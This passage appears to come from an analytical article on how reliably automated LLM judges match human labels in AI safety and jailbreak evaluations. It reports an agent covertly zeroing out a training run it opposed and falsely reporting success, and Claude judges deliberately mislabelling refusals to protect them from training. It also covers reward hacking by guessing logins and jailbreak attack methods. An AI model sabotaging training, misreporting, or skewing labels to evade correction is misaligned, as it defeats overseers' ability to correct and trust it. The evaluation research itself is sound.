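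Picking the best of 11 judges on the same 40 transcripts also tends to overstate the winner's correlation with human scores. If all 11 had a true correlation of 0.80 and luck affected each of them separately, the best one would score about 0.88 on average. The real effect is smaller because the judges share the same transcripts, and the gap to the runner-up suggests that Opus 4.1's lead is not all luck. Still, a fresh set of labelled transcripts would give a fairer estimate for the winner. Gupta and colleagues also caution that they had refined the prompts on the failures of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped those two.

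The choice of transcripts also raises the correlation. A correlation of 0.86 means that human scores account for 0.86² = 74% of the variance in the judge's scores, and the other 26% is error. Suppose the human scores in an ordinary test have half the spread, perhaps because a well-behaved target gets mostly 1s and 2s, while the judge's errors stay the same size. Halving the spread quarters the variance that human scores account for, from 74% to 18.5% of the original total, while error stays at 26%. The same judge's correlation would then be √(18.5 / (18.5 + 26)) = 0.64.

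The 12 behaviours had an average of just over three transcripts each, far too few for separate correlations. A pooled correlation would hide differences between behaviours, like those in the EMERGE benchmark. This matters because people use Bloom to measure particular behaviours. Gupta and colleagues themselves published elicitation rates for four (delusional sycophancy, sabotage on instruction, self-preservation and a bias towards the model's own work) in 16 models.

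### Agreement at the extremes, and ten altered models

Even a correlation of 0.86 leaves the elicitation rate open, because a judge can rank transcripts correctly and still score them all too high.

Gupta and colleagues reply that, because they use thresholds, the judge's accuracy at the extremes matters more to them than its accuracy across the whole range of scores. They grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), and found that Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. They also examined the few transcripts that one rated low and the other rated high. They found no systematic error, and attributed these disagreements to causes such as heavy technical jargon and different readings of borderline behaviour.

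This is more relevant than the correlation, because the high group begins at the score where a transcript counts toward the elicitation rate. However, transcripts near the line between 6 and 7 are the most likely to change the rate, and agreement was weaker in the medium group. The sample is also small. If people had put 13 of the 40 transcripts in the high group and the judge had caught 12 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 67% to 99%. Gupta and colleagues show the groups in a flow diagram but do not report sensitivity or precision at the threshold.

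Anthropic also tested Bloom without using human labels. For each of ten odd behaviours, such as flattery, defending inanimate objects and growing more cheerful over a conversation, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 a system prompt that told it to behave that way. Bloom then tested each altered model and its normal counterpart, running three suites of 50 conversations on each. The judge could not see the system prompt. Bloom's scores clearly separated the altered model from the normal one for nine of the ten behaviours.

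The test failed only for self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the normal model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no difference to detect. That is plausible, and it shows why reading transcripts is useful when a test fails. But they do not report how many transcripts they read, and they do not describe checking the nine successes in the same way.

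The test covers the whole tool, including the scenarios, which the 40 labelled transcripts do not cover. But like the test with two system prompts in the Nature reply, it is fairly easy and doesn't show whether the reported rates are accurate. The altered models were instructed with the same description of the behaviour that Bloom used to look for it, so the judge was comparing each model's behaviour with that model's instructions. In the test for emotional bonding, according to a model-written summary of the results, concerning engagement occurred in 40% of conversations with the normal Claude. The altered model scored higher, so Bloom passed, but it would also have passed if the correct figure for the normal model had been 20%.

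### Reading the transcripts the judge ranks highest

According to Anthropic's announcement of Petri, the tool's judge scores every conversation and picks out the most concerning ones for people to review. Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seed instructions for the first release. It wrote that the most valuable uses of such tools combine tracking the scores with reading the conversations carefully.

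This kind of review catches false alarms, because a reader can see whether a target that scored high for deception deceived anyone. It cannot catch misses, because nobody reads the transcripts to which the judge gave low scores. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds on every target, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges from three companies scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores. If people read the 20 highest-ranked transcripts and confirmed the judges' scores for 18 of them (90%), they still wouldn't know how accurate the judges were on the other 342, whose scores also count towards the target's published averages.

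Researchers can look for misses by planting behaviours they know about. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an auditing agent that Anthropic had developed for its Claude 4 assessment found seven of ten planted behaviours. To find them, it had to produce many potentially concerning transcripts, which a person then had to review. In the other three cases, the agent may have failed to provoke the behaviour, or provoked it without anyone noticing. Someone would have to read beyond the flagged transcripts to find out which.

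People can also read transcripts to find out why a score has changed. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic so that targets would be less likely to recognise a test. Several models then scored lower for taking drastic action on their own initiative. Staff read the transcripts and found that this was probably because the opportunities for such action now came later and among more mundane material, and some models missed them. Without reading the transcripts, they could have mistaken the lower scores for better behaviour.

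### The case studies of summer 2026

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri to search for serious misbehaviour by AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision. They wrote scenarios, ran them, read the transcripts and presented the most compelling as case studies. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main research agent on a fictional project and has objected to the next training run. It replaces the run's input with a file of zeros, so the run finishes normally but has no effect, and then reports success. It admits the change only when the project lead asks direct questions.

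Anyone can confirm that this happened by reading the public transcript, but the reported frequencies depend on a judge. Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 sort the transcripts into categories. By its labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run in 19 of 20 conversations, 11 times covertly. Kimi K2.6 did so covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 conversations.

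The published error bars show how much a rate might change with another 20 conversations, and Lynch and colleagues state that they exclude judge error. For Gemini's covert sabotage, the 95% interval around 11 out of 20 runs from 34% to 74%, so one or two wrong labels, at five points each, would matter little by comparison. Judge error matters more for the ten models with no flagged covert sabotage. Zero flags in 200 conversations suggest that the judge would flag fewer than about 1.5% of such conversations, but if it catches only half of the covert cases, the upper limit for the true rate is 3%. Lynch and colleagues report no comparison between GPT-5.5's labels and their own for these runs, but they published all 240 transcripts, so others could make one.

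The judge's task was easier because it counted only narrow, clear-cut acts. In a scenario about a founder who hides a payment to himself from investors, a model scores a hit only if it creates or changes a company record in a way that could hide evidence. Sending investors the misleading notice does not count. GPT-5.5, the judge, was also one of the models tested in this scenario, so it judged its own behaviour, recording hits in 13 of its 20 runs.

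Lynch and colleagues published no rate for one behaviour. In that case study, Claude Opus 4.5 plays an assistant at an AI company and steers a hesitant employee towards revealing a safety problem to outsiders. Each message is reasonable by itself, and the researchers had no judge that could reliably recognise the pattern, so reporting the transcripts without a percentage seems right.

### Judges that know what their labels are for

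Another case study examines the judges. Lynch and colleagues collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, such as helping to run a surveillance system, on ethical grounds. They labelled all 18 non-compliant by hand, and judges based on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same labels. They then prompted other models to judge whether Sonnet 4.6 had followed its instructions, with 90 calls per model for each prompt. In one prompt, they added that developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to discourage such behaviour in future models.

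| Judge | Wrong labels, training use stated | Wrong labels, no use stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% |

When the prompt instead threatened to penalise transcripts labelled compliant, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in only 3.3% of calls. In some of their written reasoning, the judges said they gave a wrong label because a truthful one would help to train away a refusal they considered right. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of the 18 human labels are debatable, which may explain some of the errors in the last column. It cannot explain the difference between the columns, because both use the same transcripts and human labels.

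Judges from other companies made far fewer errors with the first prompt, between 1.1% and 14.4%. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because they chose topics on which Claude models have strong views and did not look for equivalent topics for the other companies' models.

The result of checking a judge against human judgment may therefore not hold once the prompt mentions what the labels are for. These errors are also misses, so if staff read only the transcripts flagged as non-compliant, a judge can hide a refusal from them by labelling it compliant.

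With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7% of calls (6 of 90). That drop overstates the improvement, since 75.6% of calls (68) now returned no usable label, mostly because the judge declined to give one. Of the 22 usable labels, 16 were correct and 6 (27%) were wrong.

### Manual review in a system card

A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Much of its evidence on alignment comes from an automated behavioural audit. The audit consists of about 4,100 sessions per model, and each session can contain dozens of conversations. An older model, Claude Mythos 5, scored them on several dozen dimensions.

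Anthropic writes that the investigation as a whole included "manual expert review of hundreds of transcripts sampled by a variety of means", along with extensive review by models and tens of thousands of generated transcripts. The wording suggests that staff read more than the top-ranked transcripts, and if some of their sample was random, they could have noticed problems the judge missed. But the passage doesn't specify how many transcripts came from each source, whether the readers saw the judge's scores, or how often they disagreed with the judge. The Nature reply did report a result ("broadly agrees"), but without a sample size.

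The card also lists seven possible blind spots of the audit, including unrealistic scenarios, very long tasks and languages other than English. The list doesn't include judge error, but Anthropic tests for one form of it elsewhere in the card. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, a bias that could affect any later audit in which it is the judge.

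*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of an earlier card, objects that most of the evaluators came from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The objection also applies to the Mythos 5.1 audit, which had a single Claude judge. The three judges in Petri 2.0 partly address it, but agreement among them would not show that people agree with them.

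Anthropic warns that the audit's absolute scores are often hard to interpret and are mainly useful for comparing models. It makes such a comparison publicly in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which announces that the new model has the best audit scores of any model so far. A judge that is too strict or too lenient can still be used to compare models if it is equally so with every model. To test whether it is, people would have to label transcripts from at least two models, including ones with low scores.

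While Mythos 5.1 was in training, staff noticed through manual reading that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing login details. Anthropic then audited all of its computer-use training environments, found that about half encouraged or allowed such hacks, and withdrew those from future training runs until it could improve them. This discovery does not provide an estimate of how often the audit's judge is wrong.

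## A human audit of jailbreak judges

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to produce content it would normally refuse to produce. Researchers compare jailbreaks by their attack success rate, and they usually leave it to a judge to decide which attempts worked. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, made the judge part of the definition:

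attack success rate = (1/N) × Σ c(outputᵢ, behaviour)

N is the number of attempts, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if an output shows the requested behaviour and 0 if it does not.

Many evaluations allow several attempts at each request and count a success if the judge flags any of the outputs, so false alarms accumulate. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, independently each time. In 10,000 attempts, the upper limit for one popular method, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.9%. The method would therefore score close to 100% against a model that never produced anything harmful.

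### How researchers first checked the common judges

Some earlier papers searched the outputs for set phrases instead of using a classifier. Mazeika and colleagues found that the resulting attack success rates could change by up to 30% depending on how much text the target model generated. They also proposed a screening test for classifiers, with three kinds of unusual output: refusals that go on to give the harmful content anyway, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful content unrelated to the request. Many classifiers then in use did badly on it.

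HarmBench's own classifier is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, put its first human check at 600 labelled outputs, plus light tests of robustness. They tested it again on 100 outputs from another benchmark, half of them harmful by the majority vote of three people, and measured an accuracy of 83%. (Accuracy is the agreement rate when the human label counts as correct.)

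StrongREJECT scores how harmful an output is. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) compares its scores with human scores in three ways. Bias is the average of the judge's score minus the human score, so it shows whether the judge tends to overrate harm. Mean absolute error measures the size of the errors regardless of direction. The paper also reports this error separately for outputs that people scored above zero, which is useful because a judge can look accurate by correctly scoring many jailbreaks that obviously failed. The third measure is the rank correlation between human and automatic rankings of jailbreaks used on GPT-3.5 Turbo. StrongREJECT was less biased and more accurate than earlier judges, and its scores agreed well with human scores for every jailbreak compared.

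Both judges still do well in a more recent comparison. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports agreement with human labels of 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench's classifier on the JailbreakQR dataset. On a second dataset, which leaves out refusals and so contains more ambiguous outputs, StrongREJECT had an accuracy of 93.0% and an F1 score of 85.0%. F1 combines precision and sensitivity and equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Errors made up 7.0% of outputs, so true positives made up 19.8%. StrongREJECT's precision on this dataset was therefore at least 74% (19.8 / 26.8), which is the value if every error was a false positive.

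### 6,642 outputs that a judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 audit, reported a much worse result. The auditors drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and tested them on four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. They used five attack methods (direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR). StrongREJECT scored every output from 0 to 1, and people labelled only the outputs that scored above 0.5.

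The auditors labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and paid labellers on the platform Labelbox to do another 4,272. The paid labellers first had to pass a quiz of ten examples. The auditors then reviewed 90 of the labellers' assignments and agreed on whether the output was harmful in 95% of them.

Each labeller saw the original request and the output, and rated the output from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. Instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful, because the scale measured willingness to comply. Even by this generous standard, the labellers found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmful, which gives StrongREJECT a precision of 22%.

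That percentage depends on which of the paper's figures is right. The text gives 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. It also describes the number of outputs as falling from rating 1 to rating 5. If so, ratings 1 and 2 cover at least two fifths of the outputs and the harmful share is at most 60%, so the percentages must be the ones swapped. The text also calls the split "relatively balanced", which fits neither reading.

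*A Coin Flip for Safety* also gives two different totals, though this is a smaller problem. The total is 6,642 in the abstract and 6,442 in the list of contributions. The first matches the sum of 2,370 and 4,272. The abstract on the website of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, also gives 6,642 but does not mention the harmful share. The data are public, so readers can count the labels themselves.

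The auditors used the labels to test four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They selected 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pair of model and attack, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. The accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs under direct prompting to 58% on those from the larger Gemma.

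A different threshold would not have helped much. The usual test is the AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

### Judges that agree and are wrong

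Researchers who distrust a single judge often use several. To test whether this helps, the auditors gave each output a concordance score of 1 − H(p), where p is the share of judges that flag it and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. For several of the 100 requests, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

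The auditors also collected 971 outputs on which at most one of the four judges was right. If these came from the same 2,746 outputs, they make up 35% of that set. Four judges with 53% to 57% accuracy and independent errors would do this badly on only 22% to 27% of outputs. The judges therefore seem to share some mistakes, which a majority vote cannot remove.

As a remedy, the auditors propose a subset of 41 requests on which the judges did best, with an average accuracy of 70%. Part of that gain is probably luck, because they chose the requests and measured the improvement with the same labels. The subset also leaves out the harms that the judges recognise least reliably, so a model could do well on it and still be unsafe in those areas.

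### Multiplying a success rate by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, which is the share of its reported successes that people confirm. If a judge reports success on 90% of requests and its precision is 22%, the corrected rate is 0.90 × 0.22 ≈ 20%. In the case the auditors highlight, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

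The calculation is right if the evaluation stops at the first flagged output for each request. If it continues until it has five flagged outputs, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.78⁵ = 71%, provided that the errors are independent. The corrected rate would be 0.90 × 0.71 = 64%. The auditors similarly recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request. However, errors on the same request are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that misclassifies one answer about a topic may misclassify the next. Someone would have to read the outputs to find the true figure, which in this example is probably between 20% and 64%.

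Multiplying by precision also corrects only for false alarms. It leaves out harmful outputs that the judge missed, so the corrected rate is too low whenever there are any. A correction that uses both sensitivity and specificity avoids this, but it requires labels for some outputs that the judge did not flag.

Researchers can't reuse a precision figure from another paper, because precision depends on the base rate, which differs between strong and weak attacks. The auditors labelled at least 105 outputs for every pair of model and attack, enough for a rough estimate for each pair.

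### Why 50% accuracy is not the same as guessing here

The audit gives good evidence that many flagged outputs were harmless. Its accuracy figures are harder to interpret because of how the auditors chose the outputs. StrongREJECT had flagged every output in the balanced set, and half of them were harmful, so it would score 50% on that set. Any other judge that flagged all of these outputs would also score 50%, however accurate it was on outputs outside the set.

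An invented example shows how much a judge's accuracy on flagged outputs can differ from its accuracy on all outputs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful. StrongREJECT catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 297. Its precision is 90 / 387 = 23%, close to the audit's figure, but it agrees with people on 96.9% of all outputs. Now suppose a second judge is right on half of the 387 outputs StrongREJECT flagged and on 97% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 95%.

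Judges can therefore score near chance on this set and still agree with people about 90% of the time elsewhere. The AUROC does not depend on the balance between harmful and harmless outputs, but it has a similar limitation. StrongREJECT had already misclassified the harmless outputs in this set as harmful, and they are likely to be difficult for other judges too.

The auditors explain that labelling unflagged outputs would have used up their budget on obvious refusals. Their choice makes sense for studying false alarms, which inflate success rates. But without those labels, nobody knows how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, or whether it missed more from some attacks than others. If it did, the corrected ranking of attacks could be wrong. Labelling a few hundred randomly chosen unflagged outputs would have given at least an upper limit on how many it missed. The auditors' conclusion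 that judges in adversarial evaluations perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" is too broad for a sample that excludes unflagged outputs.

Errors in the human labels are unlikely to explain the low accuracy. Agreement on the 90 reviewed assignments was 95%, with a 95% interval of about 88% to 98%. Even if 5% of all labels were wrong, and every error was a harmless output labelled harmful, a perfect judge would still score about 88% on the balanced set. Differences in definition may matter more. A rating of 3 covers incomplete instructions with heavy caveats, and a judge with a stricter rubric for harm could label some of those outputs harmless without misreading them.

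### The same content in a different style

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by altering the outputs. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 outputs as bullet points, news reports or stories while keeping the meaning. New human labels, made without access to the old ones, matched them on 99% to 100% of outputs, so the rewriting hardly changed how people judged the content.

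Reformatting the outputs as bullet points made the judges slightly more accurate. Rewriting them as stories made HarmBench's classifier miss 18 of the 50 harmful outputs instead of 6. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harmful outputs than before but flagged more harmless ones. Eiras and colleagues also altered outputs to mislead the judges, again without removing the harmful content. WildGuard, which had the highest accuracy on the original outputs (93%), then classified all 50 harmful ones as safe.

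*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) explains why a high rate of agreement with human labels doesn't show that a judge recognises safe content. If 80% of the safe answers in a human-labelled dataset contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will agree with people most of the time.

One study tested 11 judges by adding an apology to an answer and asking which version was safer. The correct verdict was a tie, since the rest of the answer was unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic version almost every time, while Command R tended to favour the original. In a more realistic test with answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers shifted its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and changing the order of the answers shifted it by up to 29 points.

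Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also compared the judges with the majority vote of three people on 2,303 pairs of answers. The judges that agreed more with people were not reliably better at resisting these superficial changes. Panels of judges agreed more with people and resisted the changes better, but were still affected by them. *Judge Reliability Harness*, which introduces a tool for such tests, reports that none of four judges was reliable across four benchmarks, and that changes in formatting or wording could cause failures.

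### One judge, five target models

The target model alone can make a large difference to a judge's accuracy. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, compared two judges with human labels on outputs from five models. The paper does not give the sample size or describe the people who labeled the outputs, but its agreement rates, kappas and false positive rates all fit 149 outputs per model. The counts that follow assume that sample size.

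| Target model | Harmful by human labels | Flagged by GPT judge | GPT judge's agreement | Flagged by Llama Guard | Llama Guard's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 134 | 5 | 13% | 118 | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 140 | 14 | 14% | 119 | 79% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 108 | 29 | 46% | 99 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 104 | 99 | 89% | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 138 | 129 | 91% | 107 | 79% |

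The GPT judge's labels give DeepSeek-7B a harmful rate of 3%, the lowest of the five models, but the human labels put it at 90%. If the researchers had checked only Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini, they would have found about 90% agreement between the judge and humans and had no reason to suspect a problem. Song and colleagues note that DeepSeek sometimes switches language within an answer or mixes disclaimers with harmful advice. This may have caused the judge's errors, but they did not test this explanation.

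Song and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard marks many harmless answers as unsafe. Its false positive rate on DeepSeek's answers was 60%, but people judged only 15 of those answers harmless, so the rate represents nine answers.

It is also unclear whether the check covers the GPT judge behind the benchmark's main results. Llama Guard flagged 79% of the checked DeepSeek outputs and 83% in the main results, about what a random sample would produce. The GPT judge flagged 3% of the checked outputs and 27% in the main results. The human-check table lists GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, while the main results come from GPT-4o-mini, so these may be different judges. Song and colleagues responded to the poor agreement by adding two more judges, which gave success rates of 74% and 44% for DeepSeek, but they did not correct the original rates.

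### A judge that never reports compliance

The GPT judge's errors on DeepSeek were almost all misses, which an audit of flagged outputs would not have found. Bin Safi (2026) describes a more extreme case in *The Missing Compliance Class*. She had eight judges sort the same outputs into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. One small judge compares with her reference judge as follows on 900 outputs from Gemma 3 12B.

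| Label | Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 644 | 720 |
| Evasion | 121 | 180 |
| Compliance | 128 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 7 | 0 |

Llama-3.1-8B gave an attack success rate of zero but still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of outputs, mainly because 72% of the reference labels were refusals. Missing all 128 compliant outputs lowered its agreement by only 14 points. It labelled 96 of them evasive and the other 32 refusals.

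Two other small judges also labeled most compliant outputs evasive. Bin Safi attributes this partly to the rubric, which describes evasion as deflecting into fiction, general overviews or disclaimers. A small judge may therefore label a story evasive even if it contains the harmful instructions. She recommends publishing how many outputs a judge gives each label. This takes no extra work and would have revealed the zero immediately, although a zero can also mean that the target is safe.

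Bin Safi also had people label stratified samples of about 100 outputs from each of two target models. After reweighting, the human compliance rates were 27.1% and 28.2%, while the reference judge's rates on the same samples were 16.5% and 14.9%. Both of the judge's rates are below the 95% interval for the corresponding human rate. But the human labelers' instructions counted brief or common-knowledge answers as compliant, whereas the judges' rubric required actionable and specific information. The reference judge may therefore have missed fewer compliant answers than the gap suggests.

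## Four papers whose published counts can be recomputed

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 print enough numbers for a reader to recompute at least part of their checks against human judgment. Each also states which way its judge errs, but that claim depends on an assumption the paper does not test. Figures described below as recomputed or implied do not appear in the papers.

### A sample balanced by the judge's own labels

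In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested a way of training models to refuse harmful requests. The training data consists of pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe. The standard method shows a model these pairs in random order, while their method, Staged-Competence, moves from easy pairs to hard ones. A GPT-4o-mini judge rated 23.5% of responses harmful after standard training and 9.9% after Staged-Competence, averaged over three models and three benchmarks.

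The human check used a sample of 100 responses that the judge had labelled unsafe and 100 it had labelled safe. Two of the paper's authors labelled all 200 without seeing the judge's labels, then settled their disagreements.

| | Human: unsafe | Human: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 99 | 1 |
| Judge: safe | 13 | 87 |

The recomputed agreement rate matches the published 93%, and the recomputed kappa is 0.86. Because 13 of the 14 errors are misses, Kumar and colleagues describe their harm rates as "mild under-estimates for every method".

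That description fits the sample, where the judge's rate is 50% and the human rate is 56%. But the judge's rate is 50% only because the researchers chose equal numbers of each label. What such a sample measures directly is how often each label is wrong: 1% of the time for "unsafe" and 13% of the time for "safe". To apply this to a benchmark where the judge calls a share r of responses unsafe, the two error rates have to be weighted by how common the labels are there:

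implied true rate = 0.99 × r + 0.13 × (1 − r)

If the judge labels 10% of responses harmful, the implied true rate is 9.9% + 11.7% = 21.6%. The judge would have missed more than half of the harmful responses.

| Judged harm rate | Implied true rate | Agreement rate | Sensitivity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.0% | 93% | 88% | 0.86 |
| 25% | 34.5% | 90% | 72% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 21.6% | 88% | 46% | 0.57 |

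The agreement rate falls by only five points between the top and bottom rows, while sensitivity falls by almost half. The sample's sensitivity of 88% would therefore be far too high an estimate for a well-behaved model.

These figures are rough. The 13% comes from 100 responses and has a 95% interval of 8% to 21%, so the true rate in the bottom row could be anywhere from 17% to 29%. The calculation also assumes that 13% of cleared responses are harmful for every model, which can't be exactly right. On one benchmark, the judge flagged only 0.3% of the responses from a Yi model trained with the new method. A model that refuses nearly everything produces few harmful responses for a judge to miss, so it is hard to believe that 13% of the responses the judge cleared were harmful.

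The comparison between the two training methods is harder to settle. Kumar and colleagues argue that their improvement is "if anything, conservative", because the standard method leaves more harmful responses for the judge to miss. This is correct if the judge misses the same fraction of harmful responses from both kinds of model. With the sample's sensitivity and specificity, the true rates would then be 25.6% for the standard method and 10.0% for the new one, a gap of 15.6 points instead of the published 13.6. But if the same fraction of the responses the judge clears is harmful for both, the true rates would be 33.2% and 21.5%. The gap would then be 11.7 points, and the new method would cut harmful responses by 35% rather than 58%.

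Other results in the paper count against both assumptions. The Yi result counts against the one that gives the smaller gap. The other conflicts with the results for a LLaMA model before any safety training, where the judge flagged 90% to 94% of responses, depending on the benchmark. A judge with a sensitivity of 88% would have flagged about 88% even if every response had been harmful, so it must have caught a larger share of that model's harmful responses than of those in the sample. The sample included models without safety training as well as models trained with each method, so Kumar and colleagues could find out more by counting how many of the 13 misses came from each group. The new method does better under either assumption, but the counts don't show that its advantage is understated.

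The human check also did not cover two uses of the judge. The paper reports that the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%, but all 200 checked responses came from the three ordinary benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini also selected the training data, 10,931 pairs in which it had labelled the preferred answer safe. If 13% of those labels were also wrong, about 1,400 pairs would train a model to prefer a harmful answer. This is only a rough estimate, because the preferred answers come from older public datasets and may be easier or harder to judge than the benchmark responses.

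The choice of judge also depends on the mix of labels. GPT-4o-mini had the highest agreement of the four judges tested, two points ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5. Its agreement would fall to about 88% at a judged rate of 10%, and Haiku's might fall less or more. Kumar and colleagues report only an agreement rate for the other judges, so readers can't recalculate the ranking for a different mix of labels.

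### False alarms with and without a defence

The judge in *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite fault. The paper's defence is for models that answer spoken questions, and it adds a direction associated with refusal to the model's internal activations. The judge is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned to recognise compliance with harmful requests. Annotators labelled 500 responses from five models, some with the defence and some without. They did not know which responses were produced with the defence or what the judge had decided.

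| | Human: unsafe | Human: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 183 | 43 |
| Judge: safe | 3 | 271 |

The counts reproduce the published agreement rate of 90.8% and kappa of 0.811. They give a sensitivity of 183 / 186 = 98.4% and a specificity of 271 / 314 = 86.3%, so the judge flags nearly every harmful response but also about one harmless response in seven.

People found 37.2% of the responses in the sample harmful, while the judge labelled 45.2% harmful. If a defence reduced the true rate to 2%, the judge would label 0.984 × 2% + 0.137 × 98% = 15.4% of responses harmful. It would label 13.7% harmful even if the model never gave a harmful response.

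Lin and colleagues read all 43 false alarms and found that in each one the model clearly refuses, then adds harmless material on the topic, such as why the request is dangerous or what legitimate alternatives exist. This reading is useful because it identifies what the judge gets wrong, not only how often. Lin and colleagues conclude that their attack success rates are upper bounds and that the benefit of the defence is "if anything, under-estimated".

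If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the defence, the conclusion about the benefit holds, and the measured improvement is 0.984 + 0.863 − 1 = 0.847 times the true one. However, the false alarm rate can't be 13.7% in every condition, because seven of the eight success rates with the defence in the paper's main results (two models on four benchmarks) are below that, including two below 1%. Sampling error can't explain all of this, since four of the eight are also below 10.3%, the lower end of the 95% interval for the false alarm rate.

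False alarms must therefore be more common in some conditions than in others. If they are more common without the defence, part of the measured improvement is only a drop in false alarms. That could easily happen if the defence replaces long refusals with short ones, and Lin and colleagues derived the defence's direction from a very short refusal, "I cannot assist with that". The defence may instead produce more refusals with explanations, in which case the improvement would be understated, as Lin and colleagues claim.

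Lin and colleagues report that, without the defence, 62.0% of Qwen2-Audio's responses to 250 harmful questions contained a refusal phrase, and that the judge counted 51.6% as successful attacks. These percentages add up to 113.6%, so if they describe the same responses, at least 34 of the 250 contained a refusal phrase and the judge still counted them as successful attacks.

Some of the 34 may not be false alarms, because the list of refusal phrases includes words like "avoid" that can appear in a harmful answer. If they all were, and the judge made no other mistakes on these questions, the true success rate would be 38.0% without the defence and the published 10.8% with it. The improvement would then be 27 points instead of the published 41, which is still large. Since the 500 checked responses cover both conditions, Lin and colleagues could test this by counting how many of the 43 false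 alarms came from each condition.

### Error rates divided by the wrong total

Lin and colleagues also write that the false negative rate is "only 3/500". A false negative rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge misses, so they should have divided by the 186 harmful responses, which gives 1.6%. The error makes little difference here because the judge misses so few.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tests whether the tense and language of a harmful request affect how models respond. Said and Sani wrote 60 requests based on threats in West Africa, such as local fraud schemes. Each request appeared in English and Hausa, with four wordings in each language: present, past, future, and a more complicated one that combines past and future. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 1,440 responses in all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 64.8% of them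 unsafe.

Two experts labelled 270 of the responses. Said and Sani report 86.7% agreement between judge and humans (234 of 270), a precision of 94.4%, a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. They do not print the four cells of the confusion matrix, but readers can calculate them from the percentages. The paper mentions 26 misses, which is 9.6% of 270, and 3.7% of 270 is 10. These add up to 36, the number of disagreements, so both rates are shares of all 270 responses.

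With ten false positives, a precision of 94.4% means there were between 167 and 170 true positives. Only 167 is consistent with the published kappa of 0.692.

| | Human: unsafe | Human: safe |
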